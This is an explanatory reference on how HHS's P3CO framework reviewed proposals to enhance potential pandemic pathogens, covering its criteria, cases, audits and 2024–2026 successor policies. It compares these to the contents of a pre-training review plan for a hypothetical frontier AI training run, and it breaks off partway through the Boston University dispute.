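# What the HHS P3CO review asked to see in pathogen enhancement proposals, and what carries over to AI training plans

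## How HHS reviewed proposals to enhance dangerous pathogens

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds research on infectious disease, mostly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A small share of that research deliberately makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent so that scientists can study a dangerous change before it arises naturally. From December 2017, HHS required an extra review of such proposals before funding them, under rules called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). Reviewers considered what the work would produce, its possible benefits and harms, how the laboratory would contain the pathogen, who would do the work, and whether a safer experiment would answer the same question.

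Developers of the most capable AI models seem to face a similar problem. They spend months training a system whose abilities they can only partly predict, and anyone who wants an outside body to review the plan before training starts has to say what the plan should contain. P3CO is one of the few cases in which a government listed what to include in proposals for experiments whose product might endanger people far from the laboratory.

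### From bird flu to a ban

In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. NIH partly funded the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025), people then debated whether publication would help someone with bad intentions, and whether anyone should have run the experiments at all, since a virus can escape a laboratory by accident. Flu researchers voluntarily halted such work for about a year.

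HHS's first rule guided funding decisions only for research likely to yield H5N1 viruses that spread between mammals by respiratory droplets. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, announced it on 21 February 2013, according to *HHS Releases Framework for Funding H5N1 Research* (2013) in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety.

In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found viable smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither lapse involved H5N1, but both weakened the assurance that careful people in good facilities do not make such mistakes. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for "gain-of-function" research that was likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.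 Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 affected projects and contracts, 7 of which later received exemptions. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites an NIH count of 21 projects or awards.

During the pause, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, what should replace it. The board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks serious enough to need more oversight, and it recommended a multidisciplinary review of that subset before any funding decision. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned this advice into guidance for all federal agencies, *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of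 Review Mechanisms* (2017). The guidance was not binding, but an agency that adopted a review along the recommended lines could lift its own pause. HHS did so in December 2017 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, was the only agency that ever did. The review was therefore a condition for restarting research that the government had stopped.

COVID-19 revived the debate, with critics arguing that an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses, run by the EcoHealth Alliance with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, should have fallen under both the 2014 pause and the 2017 review. NIH concluded that the study met the criteria for neither. In May 2024 OSTP published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, which merged the P3CO rules with older rules on "dual use" research, meaning legitimate research that could be misused to do harm. The new policy also broadened the criteria,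 so that a pathogen could qualify if it would cause moderate disease, and disrupting people's existing immunity counted as a way of enhancing it. Department-level review would have continued, since NIH (2025) planned to refer the most dangerous category of proposals to HHS.

That policy never took effect at NIH. On 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order directed OSTP to write guidance for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated two days after the order, NIH rescinded its plans for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for research of the kind the order described. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026,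 more than ten months past the deadline. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gives 28 July as the date of its public release.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces case-by-case approval with a prohibition. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which has a two-part definition. The research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. The seven outcomes are:

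- greater harmfulness of the agent;
- disruption of immunity or of a vaccine's effect;
- resistance to treatment or preventive drugs, or evasion of detection;
- greater stability, transmissibility or ease of dissemination;
- a changed range of hosts or of tissues that the agent infects;
- greater susceptibility of a host population;
- the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent.

The 2017 HHS rules used nearly the same seven items, in the same order, to identify proposals that reviewers should examine with extra care. Having one of these features can now disqualify a proposal. One difference in wording is that the 2017 item on immunity excluded work with a clinical or agricultural justification. The current item has no such exception, but a footnote to the new definition still calls for weighing a contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible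 harm.

A second category, "potential" DGOF research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund it after a single independent review body for the whole government has examined it and made a recommendation. The applicant still writes a risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Under P3CO, the mitigation plan described how to carry out an enhancement more safely, but the 2026 policy defines it as a plan to ensure that no DGOF research takes place and rules out its use as a plan for performing such research.

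### Did anyone withdraw the 2017 framework?

Probably not by name. The 2024 policy would have superseded it expressly: NIH listed the HHS framework among the documents that policy replaced. But NIH withdrew the notice in which it made that statement, and in the same month treated the 2024 policy as a proposal that the coming one would replace. Nearly a year later, in April 2026, HHS still had a web page, ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, with a description of the framework in the present tense. (ASPR is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews.)

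The 2026 policy leaves the same gap. Its section on replaced documents lists the 2024 policy, the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014, and OSTP's guidance of January 2017, but not HHS's own framework of December 2017. HHS's summary of the change, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, also omits the framework. Under another clause, the policy operates alongside existing guidance except where it expressly provides otherwise, and a lawyer could cite that clause to argue that the framework formally remains in force. A document's presence on HHS's website is weak evidence that it is still in force, because in September 2026 HHS still had the replaced OSTP guidance online, on ASPR's page *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, with no notice that it had been replaced.

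The point matters little in practice, because the guidance on which HHS built the framework is gone and nearly anything that met the framework's definition of an enhanced pathogen would now fall under the funding ban. The successor review is not fully in place. Agencies have 90 days from 20 July 2026, until 18 October, to set up the new review body. Cobb notes that research NIH had already flagged remains suspended until the agencies finish their guidance and review mechanisms. P3CO is best treated as a finished review with a known design, a small number of cases and a published audit.

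### What counted as an enhanced pathogen

The review depended on two definitions. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen (PPP) as one that meets two conditions. First, it is likely to be highly transmissible and likely to be able to spread widely and uncontrollably through human populations. Second, it is likely to be highly virulent and likely to cause significant illness, death or both in people. A virus that spreads as easily as a cold but does no more harm is therefore not a PPP, and neither is one that kills most of the people it infects but rarely passes between them.

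An enhanced PPP is a PPP that results from enhancing a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or both. On a plain reading, the definition concerns the end product, so an experiment on a fairly mild strain would count if it could produce a pathogen that met both conditions for a PPP. GAO paraphrased the definition more narrowly, as covering work on pathogens that already had the potential to cause widespread disease, and the choice of reading affects which experiments are reviewed. OSTP settled the question for its 2024 policy by adding that the pathogen's starting point did not matter.

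HHS also made three exclusions. Pathogens that circulate in nature, or that someone has recovered from nature, did not count as enhanced PPPs, however dangerous they were, because the framework covered only what researchers make. The other two exclusions were for surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and for developing and producing vaccines, for instance by generating fast-growing strains. These activities were exempt because of their purpose, even when they changed a PPP's transmissibility or virulence. HHS and OSTP could also jointly decide, after consulting the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Justice, that new information about a pathogen's risks or benefits had made the review unnecessary for it.

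Applying the two conditions, which use the word "likely" four times, requires prediction because the pathogen does not exist yet.

### The path of a proposal

A scientist applied for funding as usual, and the funding agency reviewed the application for scientific merit. A proposal could go on to the special HHS review only if independent experts judged it scientifically sound and the agency was considering funding it. This kept the number of special reviews small and spared a panel of biosecurity experts from studying the dangers of experiments that were not going to be funded.

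Next the agency had to decide whether the research was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced PPP. If so, it had to refer the proposal to HHS and supply the relevant information. If not, the proposal went on like any other grant and the department never saw it. This was the weakest step in the process. GAO found that HHS had given agencies no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so two officials could judge the same experiment differently and HHS had no assurance that it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that HHS develop and document a standard. HHS had received only three referrals by September 2022, all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in this research. The low count could mean that such experiments were rare, but it could equally mean that agencies were failing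 to refer some of them. CDC and FDA officials told GAO that their agencies had not funded such work, which supports the first explanation but doesn't show how NIAID screened its own proposals.

ASPR convened a multidisciplinary group to review each referred proposal. HHS wanted the group to cover scientific research, biosafety, biosecurity, medical countermeasures, law, ethics, public health preparedness, biodefense, the rules for listed dangerous agents and public health policy, and to include the funding agency's view. The group was placed outside NIH because OSTP had encouraged agencies to house the review in an office that does not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work. The group examined a risk-benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan and judged the proposal against eight criteria, including scientific soundness and ethical justification.

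The group could then advise that the research was acceptable for funding, unacceptable, acceptable if the researchers modified certain experiments, or acceptable with particular safeguards. The framework also allowed other recommendations. If a proposal failed even one of the eight criteria, the group was to find it unacceptable.

The review group had wider expertise than the funding agency, but it could only advise the agency and had no power to reject a proposal. The agency considered the group's recommendation, made the decision, and reported it to HHS and OSTP. If it funded the research, it wrote any extra safeguards into the terms of the award and enforced them through its usual grant oversight, such as the progress reports that NIH requires. ASPR officials told GAO that they might also require the agency to notify them if approved research had unexpected results. The agency that wanted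 the research therefore decided whether to refer it for review, whether to accept the advice, and whether the laboratory was keeping its promises.

HHS enforced the review through its grants. A laboratory that broke the terms could lose its grant, and one that took no HHS grant for the work was not subject to the review. GAO described HHS oversight of privately funded research as limited. The 2026 policy has not closed that gap, since it notes that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research by all US entities will take further legislation. The gap matters a good deal for AI because private companies pay for most frontier training.

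### What a frontier training run is

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights through repeated small adjustments. A frontier training run produces, or further trains, one of the most capable models of its time.

Training usually has two main phases. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the same errors a little less likely. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet very good at carrying out instructions. In the later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an automatic checker, another model or a person scores the attempts. The program then adjusts the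 weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When the tasks involve tool use, the model can run code, search the web or operate other software during its attempts, so training rewards it for completing tasks that take many steps. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can test, use, or return to if training goes wrong. Someone could also steal it, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's consent.

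Enhancing pathogens and training AI models are similar in some ways. Both are meant to increase a capability, and researchers and developers learn exactly what they have made only after making it. The product can be copied (a virus copies itself, while weights need only a storage device and a network), and an accident or theft could harm people who never agreed to the risk. But the two also differ greatly. A virologist typically proposes one specific change to one named organism and hopes to learn something from it, whereas an AI developer wants a product that is better at nearly everything and intends to put it to use. Biologists can also draw on a long record of outbreaks when arguing about how a trait affects spread and severity. AI models have no record of comparable length, though the field is gathering evidence quickly.

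No government appears to require developers to get a training plan approved before a run begins. The European Union's AI Act comes fairly close in timing. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will, but needs no permission to continue. China's registration rules for generative AI services apply to public release, not training. The 2026 U.S. pathogen policy does not require approval of training plans either. Its prohibition does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

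### A test, and an imagined run

Because there is no legal procedure to compare, this reference compares the contents of a P3CO file with those of a training plan, a description written before the run of what the developer will train, how, with what safeguards and for what purpose. An element of the file has a meaningful analogue in a training plan if it passes three tests. First, the same question can be asked of a training plan without changing its meaning. Second, the developer can answer it with evidence before the run, rather than just promise to look later. Third, a reviewer can act on the answer, so that a bad one would lead to a refusal, a changed design or an added condition. These tests are this reference's own; HHS never used them, and no AI law contains them.

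The second part will usually be the hardest to pass, but it does not require certainty. P3CO reviewers had to judge what was "likely" for organisms that did not exist yet, using evidence such as results from related strains or a laboratory's safety record. A training plan has to offer evidence of about that quality. The third part concerns whether an answer is useful to a reviewer, which is separate from whether the reviewer has the legal power to act. For frontier training, reviewers generally lack that power at present.

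The example used throughout is an invented developer whose base model took 5×10^26 operations to pretrain, fifty times the European notification threshold. The developer plans twelve weeks of reinforcement learning with tool use on that model. From week eight, its own staff will use the model in their daily work while training continues for four more weeks. A reviewer who receives the plan before week one can test the base model directly, but also has to judge two models that do not exist yet, the checkpoint that staff start using in week eight and the finished model of week twelve.

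## What the review file contained

HHS's 2017 framework lists eight criteria that a proposal had to meet for funding, but it names only two documents that the applicant had to send in. To work out what was in a review file (all the documents that the reviewers of one proposal received), one has to combine the framework with HHS's short summaries of the four projects it reviewed, GAO's audit and later rules.

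### The eight criteria

In plain words, a proposal met HHS's criteria if:

1. independent experts had reviewed the research and found it scientifically sound;
2. the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
3. the potential benefits to society justified the potential risks;
4. no feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well at less risk;
5. the investigator and the institution had shown that they could and would work safely and securely, and that they could respond quickly to accidents, lapses and security breaches;
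6. reviewers could expect the researchers to communicate the results responsibly;
7. the type of funding allowed the government and the institution to manage the risks and oversee the work from start to finish;
8. the research was ethically justifiable.

If a proposal failed any one of these, the review group had to recommend against funding it. A large benefit could not make up for a badly run laboratory or the existence of a safer method. NIH's ordinary peer reviewers, by contrast, score individual criteria and overall impact, so a strong point can offset a weak one.

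The review group could attach conditions to a favorable recommendation, so a proposal that failed as written could still pass with changes.

Applicants did not have to supply all the evidence. The funding agency's peer review had already found the research scientifically sound before the file reached the department, and the agency also chose the type of award. The requirement for a credible pandemic threat added little, because the agency referred only proposals it expected to involve an enhanced PPP. That may be why the U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), which accompanied the policy that never took effect at NIH, dropped this criterion and kept the other seven almost word for word.

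### Two documents and an open category

Besides the risk-benefit analysis and the risk mitigation plan, the framework lists only "additional relevant factors" for the group to consider. HHS provided no form, required no headings and set no standard of evidence for either document. It listed measures that reviewers might add to a project: changes to the experimental design, stronger containment or security, evidence on whether existing drugs and vaccines would work against the new pathogen, and methods for communicating results responsibly. Applicants would presumably have done well to cover these in the mitigation plan.

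The two documents don't cover all eight criteria. A risk-benefit analysis addresses whether the benefits justify the risks, and a mitigation plan addresses much of what reviewers wanted to know about safety. But neither is an obvious place to argue about ethics or describe a search for safer methods. Reviewers must have found that material in the grant application, asked for it, or relied on what they already knew.

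The review group could judge a laboratory's competence on more than the applicant's own account. HHS officials told GAO that the group looked at an institution's history of following biosafety and biosecurity practices. The group also included officials from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and inspects the laboratories that hold them. Two of the first three projects involved highly pathogenic avian influenza, which the program regulates. For at least those two, some reviewers came from an organization with its own information about how such laboratories operated.

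HHS didn't specify in the framework who should write the two documents. In a preliminary draft of its findings on the P3CO rules, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB (2022), noted that HHS had issued no directive telling its funding agencies how to implement the framework. The investigator and the institution probably wrote the documents. The older dual-use rules already required institutions to assess the risks of certain research and draft a mitigation plan for the funding agency's approval, and GAO found that those rules applied to the two avian influenza projects. NIAID could have rewritten the documents or added its own analysis before referring the projects, but the published record doesn't show whether it did.

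HHS wanted the group that read the file to include lawyers, ethicists and public health planners as well as virologists and biosafety specialists, so a good file would have had to make sense to people outside virology. According to HHS's operating procedures, the group's chair selected the members and the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response confirmed them. The chair told GAO that the members were HHS officials. The framework allowed people from other departments to take part without a vote.

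### The four projects

The HHS page *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists every project that went through the review. NIH referred each one with a risk-benefit analysis and a mitigation plan.

| Referred | Project | Review group's finding | Funding outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses | Acceptable with changes | NIAID approved the release of funds in 2019 |
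| 2018 | Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID approved the release of funds in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | HHS has given two accounts | NIH funded only the parts without enhanced PPPs; support ended in March 2021 |
| 2024 | Unpublished; mainly enhanced-PPP work | Not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

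The file the review group received in 2018 covered two projects that had already passed peer review in 2013 and received funding. During the funding pause, the investigators had to spend the money on other work within the same awards. The review group asked for changes meant to increase the benefits as well as reduce the risks, and NIAID wrote them into the terms of the awards.

GAO obtained documentation for both awards and found that the added terms, such as a requirement for extra reporting, matched the group's recommendations. This is evidence that the group's advice had an effect, at least on the awards' written terms. GAO didn't publish the documents or indicate how long or detailed the two analyses were.

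HHS's public summary of the 2018 reviews is a few sentences long. It covers scientific merit, the funding mechanism, the balance of benefits and risks, and the lack of a safer method that would work equally well. It includes no findings on ethics, the competence of the laboratories or the communication of results. The review group must have been satisfied on those points, since failing one would have required a negative recommendation, but outsiders can't see why it was satisfied.

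The 2019 project is harder to interpret because HHS changed its account. In an earlier version of the page, written after only three reviews, HHS reported that the group had found a subset of the enhanced-PPP research acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIAID then chose to redirect all the money to approaches without enhanced PPPs. In the later version, HHS reports that the group found the enhanced-PPP components "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed", and that NIAID recommended removing them.

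Both accounts could be true. If the group accepted part of the work only with safeguards that the applicant had not offered, then none of it was acceptable as proposed. But the accounts give different impressions of who stopped the research. In the earlier one, the group was willing to let some of it go ahead and NIAID was more cautious than its advisers, whereas in the later one NIAID appears to have followed the group's refusal. GAO's audit, published in January 2023, agrees with the earlier account that the group would accept work with added safeguards, but describes the whole proposal, not just part of it, as acceptable on those terms. The later page covers the 2019 and 2024 projects in a single sentence, so the change may come from careless condensing rather than a new view of the facts. There is no way to check without the group's written recommendation.

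With so few cases, the uncertainty affects what a reader would conclude about whether this kind of review can stop anything. If the earlier account is right, the group didn't turn down a whole project until 2024. If the later one is right, it refused the enhanced-PPP work in half of the projects it saw.

### Secrecy, and the case for it

No complete P3CO review file appears to be public, and HHS's practice makes it unlikely that the most instructive ones will be released. After NIH funds a project, it publishes a description in NIH RePORTER, its public database of grants. But HHS published no proposal information for the project referred in 2024, the only one that clearly failed review, because NIAID did not fund the work.

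Letters and emails from related disputes suggest what a review file might leave out. The Intercept (2022) obtained letters in which staff at the funding agency accused the University of Wisconsin–Madison of neglecting biosafety precautions that Kawaoka had promised to adopt, and threatened to end the grant unless the university changed its plan for handling accidental exposures. A reviewer who read only a mitigation plan would have seen the promise but not the dispute over whether the laboratory was keeping it.

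The emails come from an internal NIH committee that reviewed research during the funding pause, before P3CO existed. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how the committee's members privately discussed concerns in mid-2016 about a proposal for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, presents the emails as evidence of lax oversight, but they could equally support NIH's view that reviewers speak more freely in private. Still, if doubts stay in private correspondence, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers resolved them.

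GAO assessed P3CO against five elements of effective oversight that it also applies to fields such as nuclear safety. It found shortcomings in two of them, transparency and the ability to perform reviews. HHS did not publish the qualifications of the review group's members, so GAO could not judge whether the group had the right expertise. HHS also did not explain how the group applied the eight criteria. At a public session in April 2022, a biosafety specialist pointed out that practices vary widely between institutions. Without that explanation, the specialist could not see how the group judged whether an institution could do the work safely.

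Officials gave GAO several reasons for the secrecy. The group's chair wanted to protect members' privacy and the integrity of the review, and HHS officials said people had threatened staff they believed were involved in gain-of-function research. HHS also did not want to expose applicants' intellectual property before a funding decision. NIH said confidentiality lets reviewers criticize proposals candidly.

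These are good reasons to withhold reviewers' names and the details of unfunded proposals, but much weaker reasons to withhold the review method. NIH publishes how it selects ordinary peer reviewers, how they score applications and what counts as a conflict of interest, while keeping the discussion of each application confidential. GAO made this comparison and recommended that HHS share the non-sensitive information. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The secrecy also prevented applicants from looking at an earlier case to learn what a convincing mitigation plan contained.

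GAO did not fault P3CO on independence. It described how NIAID screened outside proposals before the department saw them, first through a program officer and then through an institute committee. Still, the reviewers were fairly close to the funder. They were HHS officials reviewing work that another part of HHS was considering funding, and they received the file through that funder.

The applicant's own analysis may also be biased, because the person who knows most about an experiment usually wants to do it. The U.S. government's 2024 guidance defends having investigators and their institutions do this analysis, on the ground that they are well placed to judge how someone could misuse the results. It also recommends that people with varied backgrounds debate the assessment to expose hidden assumptions and individual biases. That helps, but they may all work for the institution that would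 receive the grant. HHS asked its reviewers to evaluate the analysis critically, but its 2017 framework did not provide for commissioning a separate estimate of the risk.

### How later rules filled in the file

The 2024 guidance made clear who would write the documents. An institution would form a review committee, called an institutional review entity, to write the risk-benefit assessments and draft the mitigation plan with the investigator. The committee did not have to start until the funding agency had found the research eligible on scientific merit. Once the committee had placed a project in the most dangerous category, the institution had 90 days to deliver the documents.

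The agency would then send the department's reviewers:

- the information about the research that they needed for the review;
- the institution's risk-benefit assessments;
- the institution's risk mitigation plan.

The item about the research is as open-ended as anything in the 2017 framework, but the U.S. government set more specific requirements for the plan. The plan had to name the investigator and the responsible officials, give the dates and details of earlier reviews, and state which category the research fell into. It also had to describe each risk the committee had found and explain how the institution would address it. Officials could ask for supporting material such as the proposal and progress reports.

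A menu of possible measures separated those already in place from those the institution would add for the project. This helps a reviewer see how much extra protection the project would get. If a plan lists twenty precautions and the laboratory already takes nineteen of them for its routine work, only one adds protection for the unusual experiment.

The guidance also required an agency that intended to fund a project to tell the department's review group at least 72 hours before starting the funding process, and it required the department to record any substantial departure from the group's advice. The group could set a threshold in advance, such as a certain increase in the pathogen's ability to cause disease, and results above it could trigger a new review. The guidance is probably the best available account of what officials, after six years of P3CO, thought a complete file needed.

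Under the 2026 policy, the file begins earlier, before an investigator applies for any federal life-sciences money. The investigator must first determine whether the work counts as DGOF research or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. If it may count, the investigator and the institution's review committee must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal. A full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan follow only if an agency is considering funding. This spares most applicants the longer documents while still telling the agency early which proposals may involve DGOF research.

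The U.S. Government has also made it riskier to write a misleading file. An official at the institution must certify that the application is accurate and truthful. The institution can lose its funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-sciences money over a deliberately false statement that the research is not dangerous. Each year, the new review body may audit up to 25 percent of all statements that research is not dangerous, whereas under P3CO the department saw only the proposals that an agency referred.

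Some of the changes respond to the complaints about secrecy and independence. The review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Its required expertise includes cybersecurity, which was not on HHS's list in 2017. The policy calls it an "independent third-party review body", although the funding agencies set it up and its members will include government officials.

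### From justifying an outcome to ruling it out

The two main documents have kept nearly the same names since 2017, but they now serve a different purpose. Under P3CO, applicants had to show that producing or using an enhanced PPP was worth the danger, and the review group approved the two 2018 projects on that basis.

In 2026 an applicant has to show that the dangerous result will not occur. The mitigation plan must include the changes to the experiments that will keep the work from becoming DGOF research, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity and restricted laboratory access. The U.S. Government does not allow applicants to use it as a plan for performing even "potential DGOF research", although that is the kind of research that requires one. The sensible reading is that the plan must remove the prohibited outcome from the project, not merely contain it.

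A reviewer who doubts a justification has to argue about values and probabilities, such as how much a better understanding of bird flu is worth and how likely an escape is, and reasonable people can disagree about both indefinitely. A claim that something won't happen is easier to refute, because one unexpected laboratory result is enough. It is also harder to establish beforehand, especially when scientists want to run the experiment because they don't know how it will turn out.

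The policy's ban extends to work with a "substantial risk" of a prohibited outcome, so an applicant need only persuade the review body that the remaining risk is less than substantial. The policy doesn't set a numerical threshold for "substantial." If the work appears to meet the definition of DGOF research at any point during the project, the investigator must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

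Benefits matter less in the new file than they did before. Applicants must still weigh them, and an agency can ask for a faster review during a declared emergency or for critical national security work if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. But applicants can no longer justify producing the prohibited outcome by showing a large enough benefit, except perhaps where work on medical countermeasures affects whether the outcome counts as prohibited.

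### What is still missing in October 2026

The review body is due by 18 October 2026. The funding agencies must issue guidance to research institutions by 17 November, after the Executive Office of the President clears it. As of 7 October, neither deadline had passed. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees, and they must have policies for identifying dangerous research before they can send a potential DGOF proposal to an agency. Even if the review body starts on time, it may have little to review until the new year.

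The body also has to write its own charter, procedures and criteria, and it did not yet exist when the U.S. Government defined the documents in some detail in 2026. HHS had published eight criteria in 2017 but left the documents almost undefined. Until the new body publishes its criteria, those eight and the seven from 2024 remain the clearest statements by US officials of what such a file should prove.

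### Which kind of file a training plan would be

The developer in the imagined twelve-week run could not write a file purely of the 2026 kind, because it is training the model to get better at writing code and operating software and can hardly promise that the model won't improve at them. For the capabilities it wants, it would have to argue, as the 2018 applicants did, that they are worth having and that the safeguards are good enough.

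The developer could make narrower promises about capabilities it doesn't want. For example, it could state in the plan that no checkpoint up to week twelve will be able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Before week one, it could support this with tests of the base model and results from earlier runs that used the same training method. A reviewer could check part of this evidence directly on the base model. The developer could also leave certain tasks out of the training, much as a virologist might drop an experiment.

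The weakness of such a promise is that skills carry over. A model that gets better at finding faults in ordinary software may also get better at exploiting them, even if no one trained it to. Evidence from the base model will probably be more convincing about week two of training than about week twelve. A reviewer might accept the claim for the checkpoint that staff start using in week eight but require new tests before training continues.

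The plan would also need to state what happens if a test shows that the promise has failed. The 2026 pathogen policy requires the work to stop. A developer that has already paid for ten weeks of computing will be tempted to switch to the other kind of file and argue that the unwanted capability is acceptable with extra safeguards. If reviewers allow that, the original promise would mean little. Before the run, reviewers and the developer would need to agree on which outcomes must not occur and describe them precisely enough for a test to detect them.

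## Describing what the work will produce

A funding agency made a prediction when it decided whether research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced PPP. Transfer and use could involve an existing pathogen, so officials could look at earlier results. For an experiment that might create one, they had to reason from the proposal. The rest of the file also depended on this prediction, because choosing suitable containment for a virus requires some idea of how it will spread.

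### What readers could learn from a proposal

Readers could probably learn most from the starting organism, since scientists often had years of data on how it spread and how sick it made people. But those data could go out of date. In its 2024 guidance, the U.S. government judged that the original strain of SARS-CoV-2 had been a pathogen with pandemic potential in early 2020, when hardly anyone was immune and there was no vaccine, but no longer was by May 2024. The strain was the same, so a forecast had to cover people's defenses as well as the pathogen.

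A proposal's hypothesis also indicated what the work might produce. An investigator who proposes to test whether a change makes a virus more transmissible must think that it might. Officials made this explicit in 2024 by telling investigators to treat a hypothesis as an expectation about the result, which ruled out the defense that a laboratory was merely testing an idea.

How relevant a result was to people depended on the test. Some laboratory mice fall ill in ways that people do not, and officials warned that a virus could become more harmful to such mice without becoming more harmful to people.

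HHS described most of the seven outcomes that called for extra care as directions of change, without amounts, so a slight increase in a virus's stability qualified as readily as a large one. This did little harm in 2017 because the list only directed attention within a review the agency had already triggered. In 2024, the U.S. government used four outcomes for its most dangerous category: greater transmissibility in humans, greater virulence in humans, evasion of immunity, and work with extinct or previously enhanced pathogens. Its examples included levels, such as the ability to spread uncontrollably, as well as directions. In 2026, the government returned to the seven outcomes, and it relies on a separate condition, significant negative consequences for society, to exclude trivial cases.

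### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

HHS never stated how probable an outcome had to be before an agency referred a proposal. One expert told GAO that some readers could take "reasonably anticipated" to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. On either reading, an experiment with a one-in-five chance of producing an enhanced PPP would not be referred for review.

HHS had pointed agencies to examples in the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's 2016 report, but GAO found that these only repeated the definition. HHS and CDC officials conceded that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were adequate, yet NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. If staff followed it, NIAID probably referred more proposals than a literal reader of the framework would have, but other agencies had no reason to do the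 same.

The 2024 definition would have brought the one-in-five experiment into review. An outcome was reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". It didn't have to be the most likely result or have a probability above 50 percent, but the definition excluded outcomes that experts considered technically possible but highly unlikely. Investigators had to consider what a range of experts would say, though they didn't have to convene a panel. This is a useful discipline for investigators who badly want to run the experiment.

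Officials illustrated the definition with an experiment on pandemic influenza that would most likely weaken the virus but might make it more transmissible. They wanted the experiment reviewed, partly because an accidental release would be so serious. That suggests a less likely outcome can still require review if it would do enough harm, although the definition itself mentions only likelihood.

The 2026 policy uses almost the same wording to define "has the potential". However, its category of potential DGOF research covers work that "could potentially result" in a listed outcome, and officials left that phrase undefined. They presumably meant the same thing by both phrases. If so, a non-trivial likelihood is enough to send a proposal to review. The policy doesn't put a number on that likelihood or on the "substantial risk" that bars funding.

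### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, virologists at Boston University posted a study of a laboratory hybrid of the original SARS-CoV-2 and the milder Omicron variant. The original virus killed all the mice, the hybrid killed 80 percent and Omicron killed none, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022). Newspapers focused on the 80 percent figure, and officials argued about whether NIAID should have heard about the experiments in advance.

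In a statement included in The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), the university said it had not told the agency because it had paid for the experiments itself and because, it maintained, the virus had gained no function. It said NIAID's money had only helped to develop tools that the team used. Emily Erbelding, a division director at NIAID, said the agency would have wanted to discuss the plan beforehand and refer it to HHS if it met the definition, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*.

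The dispute over funding depended on which experiments a grant covers. The researchers had acknowledged five NIH grants, and Lauer (2022), NIH's deputy director for extramural research, wrote to ask why. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that they should not have cited three of them. One of the three had helped pay for a system for generating variants of the virus. The team reused that system, but she considered the new experiments outside the grant's scope. The other two grants had bought shared instruments. On her account, a funder can pay for the means of making a modified virus and have no right to hear how they are later used.

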